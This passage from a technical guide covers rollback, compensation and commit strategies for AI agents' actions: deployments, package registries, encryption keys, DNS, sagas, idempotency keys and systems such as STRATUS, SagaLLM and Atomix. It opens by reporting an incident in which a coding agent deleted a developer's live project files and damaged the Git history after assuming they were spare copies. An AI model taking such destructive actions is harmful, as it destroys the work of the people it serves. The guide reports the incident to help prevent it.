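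The agent had assumed that everything it could reach from the mirror folder was a spare copy. The script damaged the files and the Git history, which was the developer's fallback. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post about the incident, and as of Antipov's report nobody had independently confirmed the number of files.

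A preview listing the real location of every file the script was about to delete could have caught the mistake, because about 87% of those files were outside the mirror. The agent could also have renamed the old mirror and built a new one beside it. Renaming a folder does not affect the folders its junctions point to, so the live project would have been safe until someone deleted the old mirror. Deleting it safely would still have required a tool that removes junctions without following them.

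## Sorting deployments and infrastructure changes

If an agent deploys a faulty new version of a program, the usual remedy is to deploy the previous version again. Engineers also call this a rollback, but a *release rollback* differs from a database rollback because the faulty version has already been live.

Suppose an agent deploys version 2 of a shop's checkout at 14:00 and redeploys version 1 at 14:20. This restores the old code, but it doesn't undo what happened in those 20 minutes. Version 2 saved 300 orders with the wrong delivery charge, emailed a confirmation to each buyer and showed an error page to 50 other customers, some of whom then bought elsewhere.

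After a rollback, the old version of a program may not work with data the new version saved. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an article by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a new version that compresses data before saving it. The old version doesn't decompress data, so it fails on everything the new one saved. According to the article, changes to how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason a deployment can't be rolled back.

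Such a change can be as small as one number. In another of the article's examples, a new version changes how often servers signal to each other that they are alive, from every five seconds to every ten. While both versions are running, the old servers go more than five seconds without a signal, treat the new ones as failed and close the connection. A classifier that judges a deployment by the size of the code change would miss this problem.

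### Four parts with separate classes

A deployment can change four things, and each needs its own class.

| Part | How to go back | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact (the built program) | Redeploy the old build | Restorable if the old build still exists and can read the current data |
| Configuration (settings such as limits and addresses) | Write back the old values | Restorable if the agent recorded them |
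| Schema | Run a reverse migration | Restorable until the database holds data that the old schema has no place for |
| Effects on users | Refund, correct, apologise | Compensable or irreversible |

Configuration changes need as much care as code changes. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing changes gradually, attributes most of the company's incidents to new program versions or new configuration. The chapter also recommends builds that always produce the same output from the same source. Otherwise, an agent that has lost the old build and recreates it may get a slightly different program.

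For deployments to a live service, a practical rule is for the service's owner to decide in advance how many failed requests are acceptable, and to class a deployment as compensable if it will probably cause fewer than that. Without this threshold, a strict classifier would call almost every such deployment irreversible, which would make the label useless, because the worst effect decides the class and some request might fail.

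### Canary releases

In a *canary release*, the new version first handles a small share of the traffic while the old one handles the rest. If a service receives 1,000 requests a second and the canary takes 1% of them for ten minutes before a rollback, the new version handles:

1,000 × 0.01 × 600 seconds = 6,000 requests

Sending all traffic to the new version for the same ten minutes would have exposed 600,000 requests. If the fault makes one request in five fail, the canary causes 1,200 failures instead of 120,000.

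However, a small canary is hard to monitor. In this example, it raises the service's overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so Google advises counting each version's errors separately. A small canary can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 requests triggers it. After the full release, the same fault would cause about 360 failures an hour.

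The damage can also spread beyond the 6,000 requests, because a canary often shares a database with the old version. If one canary request saves a lamp's price as $4, the old version will also sell the lamp for $4. Rolling back stops being easy when the canary saves data that the old version can't read. It is still easy after the canary's share of the traffic increases, but more requests will have failed.

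*L3M* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, limits tools in a similar way. It puts Git pushes in the same permission tier as file edits, which the system can undo, because the agent may push only to named remote repositories. The design still records that a push has no undo. This separation is sensible because limiting where an action can reach does not help anyone recover from it.

### Feature flags

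A *feature flag* is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. A team can deploy a new checkout with its flag off, turn the flag on later and, as AWS notes, turn it off again without redeploying.

This works only until someone removes the flag and the old checkout code, a cleanup task that coding agents often do. It stops working sooner if the new checkout saves orders that the old one can't read. Turning on a flag can release a feature to every user at once, even though it may look like a minor settings change, so the action's class depends on what the flag controls.

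### Blue-green deployment

*Blue-green deployment* uses two complete copies of a system. Blue serves the users while the team tests the new version on green. When the new version is ready, a router sends all the traffic to green. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010), an early description of the method, explains that the team can return to the old version by switching the router back to blue. In AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS*, blue keeps running for a set time after the switch. After blue shuts down, the team can only go back by starting the old version from scratch.

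For a system that stores data, switching back to blue may stop being easy much sooner. Redgate's *How to Avoid Rollbacks in Database DevOps* points out that if each copy has its own database, blue's database lacks every change made since the switch. A shop could therefore switch back easily only until green takes its first order. At two orders a minute, switching back after half an hour would leave 60 orders missing from the live database.

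*Blue Green Deployment* suggests sending each transaction to both the blue (old) and green (new) environments, or running green in read-only mode for a while before it accepts writes. When GitHub upgraded MySQL on more than 1,200 machines, it similarly kept enough copies on the old version to switch back (Willison, 2023). The blue and green environments can also share one database, but then both versions of the program must work with the same schema.

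### Migrations that add before they remove

*Expand/contract* is a way of changing a schema so that both versions work during the transition. Hodgson (2023) describes an expansion in which the program starts writing to both the old and new schemas. The contraction removes the old schema only after every part of the system supports the new one.

The payments company Stripe used this pattern when it changed its records from one subscription per customer to several. The table lists the steps in Willison's order.

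| Step | Reads from | Writes to | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start writing to both tables | Old | Both | Stop using the new table |
| Change where the program reads | New | Both | Read from the old table again |
| Stop writing to the old table | New | New | Copy the later changes back first |
| Remove the old data | New | New | Restore a backup, then copy the later changes |

After the third step, a team can't easily switch back to the old table, because that table starts to go out of date. The team can lose this option earlier if a customer buys a second subscription, since the old table can store only one per customer. A team that wants to be able to switch back should delay offering multiple subscriptions until it trusts the new table.

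AWS uses a similar method for stored files. For example, version 1 of a program reads and writes XML. Version 2 can also read JSON but still writes XML, and version 3 starts writing JSON. The team can safely return from version 3 to version 2, but version 1 can't read the JSON files that version 3 has written. An agent told to "go back to a version that worked" might choose version 1 and cause a second outage.

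AWS usually waits a few days between the two deployments, to be fairly sure that nobody will need version 1 again. It also checks that every server has version 2, because some deployment tools report success after reaching only a minimum number of servers. It tests rollback by installing the new version on half of a test system, then on the rest, and then returning the whole system to the old version. A deployment that has passed this test can be labelled "restorable" with much more confidence than one that only has an old build on file.

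### Publishing packages

A package is a bundle of code that other people's projects download, often automatically. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets the owner of a new package remove it within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. A stranger can therefore prevent its removal, even within the first hour, by publishing another package that depends on it.

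Removing a package doesn't restore the earlier state either. Nobody can reuse the version number, the owner can't reverse the removal, and people who have downloaded the package still have it. If an agent publishes version 2.1.0 with an ordinary bug, it can publish 2.1.1 and mark the old version as deprecated, which adds a warning but leaves it available. The mistake is compensable if the owner accepts that remedy. Publishing a package that contains a customer's records is irreversible.

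Deleting a package can do more harm than publishing one. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) gives the example of a maintainer who deleted atomicwrites from PyPI, the Python package registry, in 2022 without realising that every earlier release would go too. This broke many projects that used the package, and an administrator had to restore it. PyPI then allowed owners to delete packages at any time, and *PEP 763* proposed a 72-hour limit. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because Python's formal proposal process was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policy.

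A PyPI owner who deletes a faulty file can't upload a corrected one under the same name, according to an announcement quoted by Cordasco (2015). PyPI's *Yanking* describes a safer alternative, which is to yank the release. Installers then ignore it unless a project specifies that exact version, so existing projects keep working.

### Cloud resources and encryption keys

If a web server stores no data, an agent can usually recreate it from its configuration. If an agent deletes a disk that holds data, as in the PocketOS case, it can restore the data only if it can read a separate backup that survives the deletion. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even though it relies on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery.

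If a provider can't change a setting in place, tools that build infrastructure from a written description may delete the resource and create a new one. A classifier should therefore read the tool's preview and treat "replace" as "delete" for any resource that holds data.

Deleting an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including backups. For this reason, AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), during which an authorised user can cancel the deletion. For keys that protect payments, the period is 3 to 180 days. Scheduling a deletion is restorable until the period ends if the agent has permission to cancel it.

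Nobody can use the key while it is waiting for deletion, so a program that needs it should fail in time for someone to notice. But some resources keep working until they next need the key, and a key used only for a quarterly report may be gone before anyone misses it. Some types of key also have a public half, which outsiders can keep using to encrypt messages without getting an error. After the deletion, nobody can read those messages. An agent that is unsure whether a key is still in use should disable it instead, which also stops its use but sets no deadline.

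### DNS records and credentials

A DNS record translates a name such as shop.example into a server's address. Other networks keep copies of the record for a period set in the record, called its *time to live*. Suppose the time to live is one hour, and an agent enters a wrong address at 14:00 and corrects it at 14:10. A network that looked up the name at 14:09 may keep using the wrong address until 15:09.

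The agent restores the record in a second, but some visitors go to the wrong place for almost another hour. If the agent had given the new record a time to live of five minutes, the last wrong copies would have expired by about 14:15. The change is compensable if the wrong address leads nowhere and the owner accepts the lost visits. It is irreversible if the address leads to somebody else's server, because visitors may send their passwords there.

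*Rotating* a credential means replacing a password or key with a new one. If the agent deletes the old key first, every program that still uses it stops working, and the agent often can't recreate the key because many providers show it only once. A safer order is to create the new key, switch the programs over, disable the old key and delete it some days later. The agent can easily reverse the change until it deletes the old key. But if a key has leaked, someone should disable it at once, as with a password pushed to a public repository, even if that causes an outage.

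### STRATUS: an agent that undoes failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help and undo their own failed repairs. The agents work on Kubernetes, a platform for running programs across many machines. An operator describes the arrangement they want, such as three copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match. STRATUS can often undo a change by restoring the earlier description.

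In STRATUS, one agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, but neither may change anything. A third carries out a repair. STRATUS records each change on a *stack*, a list that it reads from the latest entry back, along with the earlier state of whatever the change affected. If a repair deletes one running copy of a program and then changes the program's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second settings change, then the first, then the deletion. Gray used the same reverse order. The undo agent follows the stack mechanically and does not decide what to undo.

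A severity score determines whether a repair stays in place:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts in state s, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. A repair may contain at most 20 commands. If the score is no higher after the repair than before it, the repair commits. Otherwise the undo agent restores the earlier state.

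Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*. If severity starts at 15, committing a repair leaves it at 15 or lower, and undoing a repair returns it to its level before that repair. Severity is therefore never above 15 once a repair has been committed or undone, however many the agent tries. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time.

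To make the first assumption plausible, STRATUS rejects actions that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also blocks chained shell commands because the researchers could not check every possible combination.

The rule limits severity after a repair but not during one. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The intermediate values, which Chen and colleagues describe as hidden, are hidden only from the other agents, and customers still notice when their requests fail in the meantime. The rule would also let a repair commit if it damaged data without setting off an alert.

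The researchers tested STRATUS with the language model GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures. They also ran it without undo, and with only one attempt per problem.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% solved | 11.1% solved |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% solved | 50% solved |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% solved | 50% solved |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of problems STRATUS solved from three to nine, probably because failed repairs left the system harder to fix when they weren't undone. The best competing agent solved six. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the ITBench problems, the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs, so it rarely needed to reverse anything. A restart would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

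The AIOpsLab result is encouraging but comes from only 13 problems. The full system's success rate fell to between 33% and 56% when the researchers made the model's output more random. Undo and retries also take time. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem, against 223 for the best competitor. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with very little from live services.

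Kang and colleagues object that people can audit STRATUS's undo sequence only after the repair has run, because the stack fills up as the agent works. POLAR derives its sequence before the repair runs. The objection is fair, though STRATUS does check in advance that each command has some undo.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the undo may not cover data inside applications or interactions with outside systems. If a faulty repair causes a shop to charge 40 customers twice, restoring the Kubernetes settings does not refund them. The lock that allows one writer at a time applies only to STRATUS's own agents. Suppose a repair reduces a program from five copies to three, and an engineer working on the same outage then raises it to ten. If the repair fails, the undo agent will set the number back to five and discard the engineer's change.

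## Writing compensating actions for steps already committed

If a faulty repair charges 40 customers twice, the remedy is 40 refunds. Someone has to write the refund step, decide when it runs and make sure no customer gets two refunds. The saga is the usual way to organise such compensating actions across a long task.

### The saga guarantee

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, set out to solve a performance problem. A database transaction that runs for hours normally locks the data it uses until it commits, so other transactions have to wait. They proposed splitting it into shorter transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that commit one by one, and giving each of them except the last a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The last one needs none because the saga is complete once it commits. The database system then guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

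T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ (for some j < n)

Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights and the fourth turns out to be full. The first three bookings have already committed, so the system uses *backward recovery*, canceling the third, then the second, then the first.

In *forward recovery*, the system finishes the saga instead. After a crash, it discards the step that was running and continues from a *save-point*, a stored record of how far the program had got. If it has a save-point before every step, it needs no compensations. But this works only if every step will succeed after enough retries. Garcia-Molina and Salem's example is a bank that calculates interest on all its accounts, where there is never a reason to undo earlier steps.

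A database can roll back an ordinary transaction using only the old values in its log, but a compensation is a program that must survive a crash. Each step in a saga therefore ends by logging the name of its compensation and the details it will need. An orchestrator can do the same for an agent. For example, when the agent creates a cloud server, the orchestrator can log the command that deletes that server, so the cleanup doesn't rely on the language model to identify it.

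### Unfinished work that others can see

An ordinary transaction also has *isolation*, meaning other transactions can't see its unfinished work. A saga lacks it, because the effects of each step are visible as soon as it commits.

Garcia-Molina and Salem give an example of a long transfer that withdraws money in its first step and pays it into another account in its third. Between those steps, the amount exists only in the program's memory, so an audit would show money missing. They propose that the first step write the amount to a table of funds in transit, which the audit must include. An agent that moves customer records between two systems could similarly list the records in transit where other programs can find them.

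Such a table doesn't help when someone acts on the unfinished work. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight, the airline turns another customer away, and the agent then cancels. The seat is free again, but the other customer may have bought a train ticket.

### When a compensation is sound

In 1990, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz proposed a test for compensating actions, which Colombo and Pace describe in their 2011 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*. In this test, a transaction T is followed by its compensation T′, and other transactions use data that T can change. T′ is *sound* if the final state is one that those other transactions could have produced had T never run. Cancelling the agent's booking of the last seat fails this test, because without that booking the other customer would have had the seat.

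A compensating action can fully undo an agent's change to a simple counter. Suppose a flight has 120 bookings. An agent adds one, and three other customers then book, which makes 124. If the agent's compensation writes back 120, it erases the three customers' bookings. If it subtracts one, the result is 123, which is what the count would have been without the agent's booking.

Subtracting works because additions and subtractions *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the result. Let D be everything the other transactions do between T and T′. If T′ commutes with D, and T′ exactly undoes T when nothing happens in between, then:

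T′ ∘ D ∘ T = D ∘ T′ ∘ T = D

As before, the right-hand change comes first. Commuting allows T′ to move next to T, where the two cancel out and leave only D.

Overwriting a field usually doesn't commute with other changes to it. Suppose a product costs $40 and an agent sets the price to $50 by mistake. A colleague then raises all prices by 10%, which brings the product to $55. Without the agent's mistake, the price would now be $44.

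| Compensation | Resulting price |
|---|---|
| Write back the old price | $40, without the colleague's increase |
| Subtract the $10 that the agent added | $45, because the increase also applied to the agent's $10 |
| Apply the colleague's increase to the old price | $44 |

Only the third compensation is sound, and whoever writes it has to know what the colleague did. Designing the original action so that its compensation commutes with later changes is much easier. An agent that gives a customer a $20 credit should add a $20 entry to the account's history instead of overwriting the balance. The compensation is then an entry of −$20, whatever else has happened to the account.

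Even updates to a counter can fail to commute when a decision depends on its value. On a full flight, "book a seat if one is free" succeeds only if it runs after a cancellation, but the order doesn't matter when the plane is half empty.

### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

A saga with backward recovery needs a compensation for every step but the last, and many tasks include a step that has none. In 1990, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues addressed this problem for tasks that span several independent databases. Their model lets a task mix steps that have a compensation with steps that don't, and replace a failed step with an equivalent one, such as a booking with a different airline. Researchers call such tasks *flexible transactions*, and *Ensuring Relaxed Atomicity for Flexible Transactions in Multidatabase Systems* (1994) examines the order in which their steps have to commit.

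This research distinguishes three kinds of step. A *compensatable* step can be undone after it commits, so the term covers both restorable and compensable actions. A *retriable* step will eventually succeed if the system keeps repeating it. A *pivot* is neither, so it may fail permanently, and it can't be undone if it succeeds.

Compensatable steps should run first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Every step before the pivot must be compensatable, because the task has to back out if the pivot fails. Once the pivot has committed, the task can only go forward, so every later step must be retriable.

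A task can normally have only one pivot. With two, the first might commit and the second fail, and the task could then not finish or be undone. A flexible transaction can avoid this if it has a fallback that is certain to work. For example, if a courier refuses a parcel after the customer has made a payment that can't be reversed, the shop can send it by ordinary post.

Gray's prelude also ended at the first action that had no undo. The newer rule adds that any action after the pivot must be retriable. An email can safely follow the pivot because it is retriable, even though it is irreversible.

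### A software release in five steps

Suppose an agent has to release version 2.1.0 of a company's public package, together with a new server feature that the package uses.

| Step | Kind | If this step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column to the database | Compensatable: drop the column | Stop |
| 2. Deploy the new server build with the feature off | Compensatable: redeploy the old build | Drop the column |
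| 3. Publish the package | Pivot | Redeploy the old build, then drop the column |
| 4. Turn the feature on | Retriable | Try again |
| 5. Email the customers | Retriable | Try again |

Publishing is the pivot because the registry may reject the package, and once it's accepted, nobody can recall the copies people download. If the agent sent the email first and the registry then rejected the package, customers would have read about a version that doesn't exist.

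Step 4 shouldn't go earlier, even though the agent can turn the feature off again in a second. Once the feature is on, customers store data in the new column, which invalidates the compensation for step 1. An agent planning a saga has to check how each step affects the compensations for earlier steps.

Calling a step "retriable" is also a prediction that it will eventually succeed. If the login for the mail service has expired, step 5 will fail however often the agent repeats it, so the agent should test the credentials for steps 4 and 5 before it publishes anything, while it can still back out.

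### Compensations that fail

Colombo and Pace note that formal proofs about compensation generally assume that every compensation succeeds. Garcia-Molina and Salem considered what happens when one fails. A compensation with a bug will probably fail the same way each time it runs, and the saga can then neither finish nor back out.

"Sagas" suggests writing a second version of the compensation that reaches the same result by a different method, in case the first version fails. Otherwise, a programmer has to repair the first version before the saga can continue. The paper calls manual repair inelegant but practical, since a waiting saga holds no locks and doesn't delay other transactions. However, the saga's partial results stay visible in the meantime.

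If a compensation fails, the orchestrator should also stop before running the remaining ones and tell a person which steps remain in effect. In an online bookshop that Colombo and Pace describe, cancelling an order means unpacking the books and then adding them back to the stock count. If the unpacking fails, the shop shouldn't increase the count, because the books are not back on the shelf. In the software release, if the agent can't redeploy the old server build, it shouldn't remove the new column, because the new build still uses it.

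A step can also fail halfway. In a saga, each step is a transaction, so the database rolls back a half-finished one automatically. But a deployment that stops after updating three of ten servers stays that way, so its compensating action has to check which servers have the new build.

### Compensations that run twice

Suppose the orchestrator sends a refund and crashes before it records that the refund went through. After the restart, it can't determine whether to send the refund again.

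Subtracting one from the flight's 124 bookings cancels the agent's booking and keeps everyone else's. But if that compensation runs twice, the count falls to 122, which is one too few. Writing back the original count of 120 is idempotent, so it can be repeated safely, but it erases other people's bookings.

An *idempotency key* solves this. It is a unique label that the orchestrator attaches to a request and reuses whenever it retries that request. The service stores the key along with the result. If a request arrives with a key that the service already has, it returns the stored result and does nothing else. In a database that the team controls, the key and the change can go into one transaction:

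```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO completed (key) VALUES ('trip-7/cancel-flight-1');
UPDATE flights SET booked = booked - 1 WHERE id = 12;
COMMIT;
```

The table accepts each key only once. If the orchestrator runs these commands again, the `INSERT` fails, the program rolls back, and the count stays at 123.

The orchestrator should create the idempotency key and log it before sending the first request. If the language model writes a new key for each attempt, the service will treat a retry as a new request. A booking and its cancellation need different keys, or the service may treat the cancellation as a repeat of the booking. Many services delete old keys after a while, and a retry after that can still repeat the action.

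Keys alone don't help if the requests arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a booking request is delayed in the network, the orchestrator gives up and sends a cancellation, and the booking arrives afterward. If the service ignores the cancellation because there is nothing to cancel yet, it will then accept the booking and leave the customer with an unwanted seat. To prevent this, the service has to remember the cancellation and refuse the late booking.

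### Compensations with effects of their own

A compensating action can have effects of its own, so a classifier should classify it separately, as it would any other action. Cancelling a hotel booking may incur a fee, and the bookshop in Colombo and Pace's example emails the customer when it cancels an order. Running `git revert` on a branch that deploys automatically releases a new version of the program to users. An agent that is allowed to book a hotel without asking isn't necessarily allowed to pay a $200 fee to cancel it.

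### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents working on one task. In its main example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000, then make five bookings in order: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. The compensating action for each booking is to cancel it.

SagaLLM stores what a cancellation needs, such as booking references and deadlines, outside the language models' memory. It also keeps a *dependency graph*, which records which operations depend on others and under what conditions. If a booking fails, the system uses the graph to find what else to cancel, and the agents replan only the affected part of the trip. Separate validation agents check the results, because Chang and Geng don't trust a language model to find its own mistakes.

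The paper claims that a failed task leads to a "coherently compensated return to the original state", but its own compensations include cancellation fees, so the original state is not fully restored. The order of the bookings is also risky if the flights are non-refundable. Each flight is then a pivot, and the return flight may sell out after the traveller has paid for the outbound one. It would be safer to reserve refundable hotels first and then buy both flights on one ticket, which leaves only one pivot.

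The experiments in March 2025 covered two planning scenarios, each with and without a disruption, and four language models of the time. In one scenario, Pat drives to an airport to collect two wedding guests and arrives at 12:40. At 1:00 an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan has Pat leaving the wedding venue for the airport at 1:05, although he has already arrived there. An agent that makes the same mistake while recovering from a failure might cancel a booking it never made or fail to cancel one it did make.

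SagaLLM guards against this by logging completed actions in a form that the planning agents can't change. The results illustrate why a recovery plan should start from a log. But the paper reports only individual plans, and the agents made no real bookings, so the results don't show how often SagaLLM's compensations would work. One of the four models, GPT-o1, found a workable plan after the accident even without SagaLLM.

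TaskVM, the system that operates applications through their screens, also builds its recovery plan only from logged actions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials, while two agents with no rollback function did so in none of their eight. TaskVM also numbers each phase of a task, increasing the number when the user changes the goal. If the agent then proposes an action from an earlier phase, TaskVM discards it. Without such a check, an agent might book a hotel while the orchestrator is cancelling the trip.

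### Earliest-conflict rollback

A user can also make a completed step wrong by changing the request, as when the indoor dinner became an outdoor barbecue. Zhai and colleagues call their method for this case *earliest-conflict rollback*. It works in three stages:

1. Go through the completed actions from the first one onward, and ask a language model whether each compensable or irreversible action still fits the new request. Stop at the first that doesn't, action i.
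2. Undo action i and everything after it. Run the exact inverse of each restorable action and the compensation of each compensable one, and use a fallback for irreversible ones.
3. Cut the agent's memory back to just before action i, and make a new plan from there.

The second stage of the published algorithm runs forward from action i, whereas a saga compensates in reverse. Forward order can fail. For example, if the agent created a folder and then a file inside it, an ordinary command to remove the folder will fail because the file is still there.

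Zhai and colleagues prove that going back to just before action i costs the least, counting both compensation and discarded work. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The completed work fits the new request exactly when each compensable or irreversible action in it does.
- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

Given these assumptions, the proof is short. The agent has to go back at least as far as action i, and going back further is never better. The paper also says this is the only best point, but that doesn't follow, because the assumptions allow an earlier point to be equally good.

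The first assumption fails for a budget. If the user lowers the limit to $500, a $300 flight and a $300 hotel together exceed it, but checking each action separately finds no conflict. The second fails when a travel agency cancels a whole trip for free but charges $80 to remove only the hotel.

The theorem also compares only different rollback points. Suppose action 3 conflicts with the new request and action 9 is an unrelated booking that the user still wants. Earliest-conflict rollback cancels both. A system with a dependency graph like SagaLLM's could cancel action 3 alone, which may be much cheaper.

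Zhai and colleagues tested the method in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each method they compared. A separate language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table gives averages per run. Tokens are the pieces of text that the models process.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
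| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and start over | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Continue with the new request, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Earliest-conflict rollback discarded 14.6 times fewer completed actions than starting over, but it used about 17% more tokens.

The size of the saving depends on how the researchers set up the test. Every changed request contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. In the paper's worked example, the agent had completed nine steps when the request changed, and the rollback kept eight of them. The average of 0.78 discarded actions suggests that most runs were similar. If the changed request had contradicted the first of the nine actions, the rollback would have discarded all nine, just like starting over.

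Undoing the conflicting action helped most when the user narrowed the request, scoring 2.72 against 1.92 for undoing nothing. When the user only added something, the two were almost equal, at 3.60 and 3.63. Averaged over all types of change, undoing the conflicting action scored 0.18 points higher than undoing nothing with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.03 higher with GPT-4o-mini.

Because the tools were simulated, the runs also say little about compensations that fail, arrive late or cost more than expected.

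The paper's broader claim is that no algorithm can fully satisfy a new request that conflicts with an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that this follows from the definitions, because an irreversible action is one that nobody can acceptably compensate. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim. Their definition also includes actions that would be prohibitively expensive to compensate, and for those, compensation is possible but nobody is willing to pay for it.

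## Holding effects back until the whole task can commit

An email can't be unsent, but an orchestrator can wait to send it until the rest of the task has succeeded. Gray's 1981 design already did this with "real actions", his term for actions that can't be undone. If a task spans several systems, they have to agree on when to make their changes permanent, and the standard method for this in databases is two-phase commit.

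### Two-phase commit

Suppose a company keeps its European and American customers in separate databases, and an agent moves one customer from Europe to America. The deletion and the insertion must both take effect, or neither. In *two-phase commit*, a separate program called the coordinator makes that decision for both databases:

1. Prepare: the coordinator asks each database to get ready. Each one saves its change to disk without making it visible.
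2. Vote: a database that has saved its change votes yes, and from then on it may not abandon the change on its own. A database that can't make the change aborts, for example because the customer number is already in use there.
3. Decide: if both databases have voted yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to its own disk and sends them the decision. If either has aborted or failed to answer in time, it sends "abort".

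The coordinator's write to disk is the commit point, like the single commit record in the bank transfer. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) count 3N − 1 messages for N databases when one database votes without being asked, or five messages in this example.

The method is known to stall if the coordinator crashes after both databases vote yes. The European database can't safely commit, because the coordinator may have decided to abort, and it can't safely abort, because the American database may already have received the order to commit. Both have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator, and they usually keep the customer's rows locked in the meantime. Gray and Lamport propose spreading the decision over 2F + 1 coordinators, which can continue as long as F + 1 of them work. Three coordinators can therefore survive the loss of one, but this requires more messages.

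Extra coordinators don't help with most of an agent's tools, because those tools can't prepare. A mail server either accepts a message for delivery or refuses it. It has no command to hold a message and guarantee delivery if the coordinator later commits. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and file operations also lack a prepare step. The orchestrator can't get a vote from such a tool, so it can only control when to call the tool.

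### The output commit problem

The timing of an effect matters even if the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent emails a customer an offer of a $40 refund at step 12, and the orchestrator then crashes. It restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 10, and the agent repeats steps 11 and 12. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the second email may offer $60. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* notes that repeating a nondeterministic operation can produce either a duplicate effect or a different one.

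Engineers call this the *output commit problem*. According to *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020), a system should publish output only when the state that produced it is certain to be recoverable. In the refund example, the orchestrator should save the finished email with its idempotency key before it sends anything, so that after a crash it can resend the same text with the same key.

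This rule protects against crashes but not bad decisions. For an agent, it is often better to use a stricter rule and have the orchestrator release an irreversible effect only after every step that could fail has succeeded.

### Drafts, outboxes and reservations

The simplest way to hold an effect back is to make a draft. An agent can save an email in the drafts folder or put code on a private branch, and both can be undone until someone sends the email or merges the branch. The agent shouldn't have permission to send or merge, because it may do so too early.

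An *outbox* ties a message to a database change. The agent's tool writes the message to a table in the same transaction as the change:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 5012;
INSERT INTO outbox (key, recipient, body)
  VALUES ('cancel-5012', 'client@example.com', 'We have cancelled ...');
COMMIT;
```

A separate program reads the table and sends the messages it finds. If the transaction rolls back, both the cancellation and the message are removed. Each row has an idempotency key in case the sending program crashes and has to send a message again.

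Some services offer a reservation that the customer later confirms or cancels, a pattern known as *try-confirm-cancel*. A hotel might hold a room for 30 minutes. If the coordinator crashes, the hotel doesn't have to wait for it to recover, as a prepared database would, because the hold expires. But if the hold expires after the airline has confirmed the seat and before the room is confirmed, the traveller has a flight but no room.

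*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* gives an example in which a hold would have saved money. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. If it had first requested prices or holds for both, it would have discovered the problem before paying.

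### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, combines several of these methods. Every tool gets an *adapter*, a small wrapper that lists which resources a call reads or changes and classifies the call's effect. The class determines when the tool runs.

| Atomix class | Examples | During the task | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
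| Reversible | Refundable booking, database write | Tool runs at once and returns its real result | Effect stands | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stages the write and acknowledges it | Atomix applies the write | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | Atomix holds the call and reports it as queued | Tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

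An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car needs real confirmations, so Atomix makes those reservations immediately but holds the email to the traveller until the whole task can commit. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations, latest first, and discards the email. Any cancellation fee still applies.

Atomix can't send the email until the task is complete, so the orchestrator *seals* the transaction once every call has returned or been cancelled. Sealing fixes the list of resources and effects, and Atomix aborts the transaction if a call tries to add anything afterward. Without a seal, the email could go out while a slow booking request was still running.

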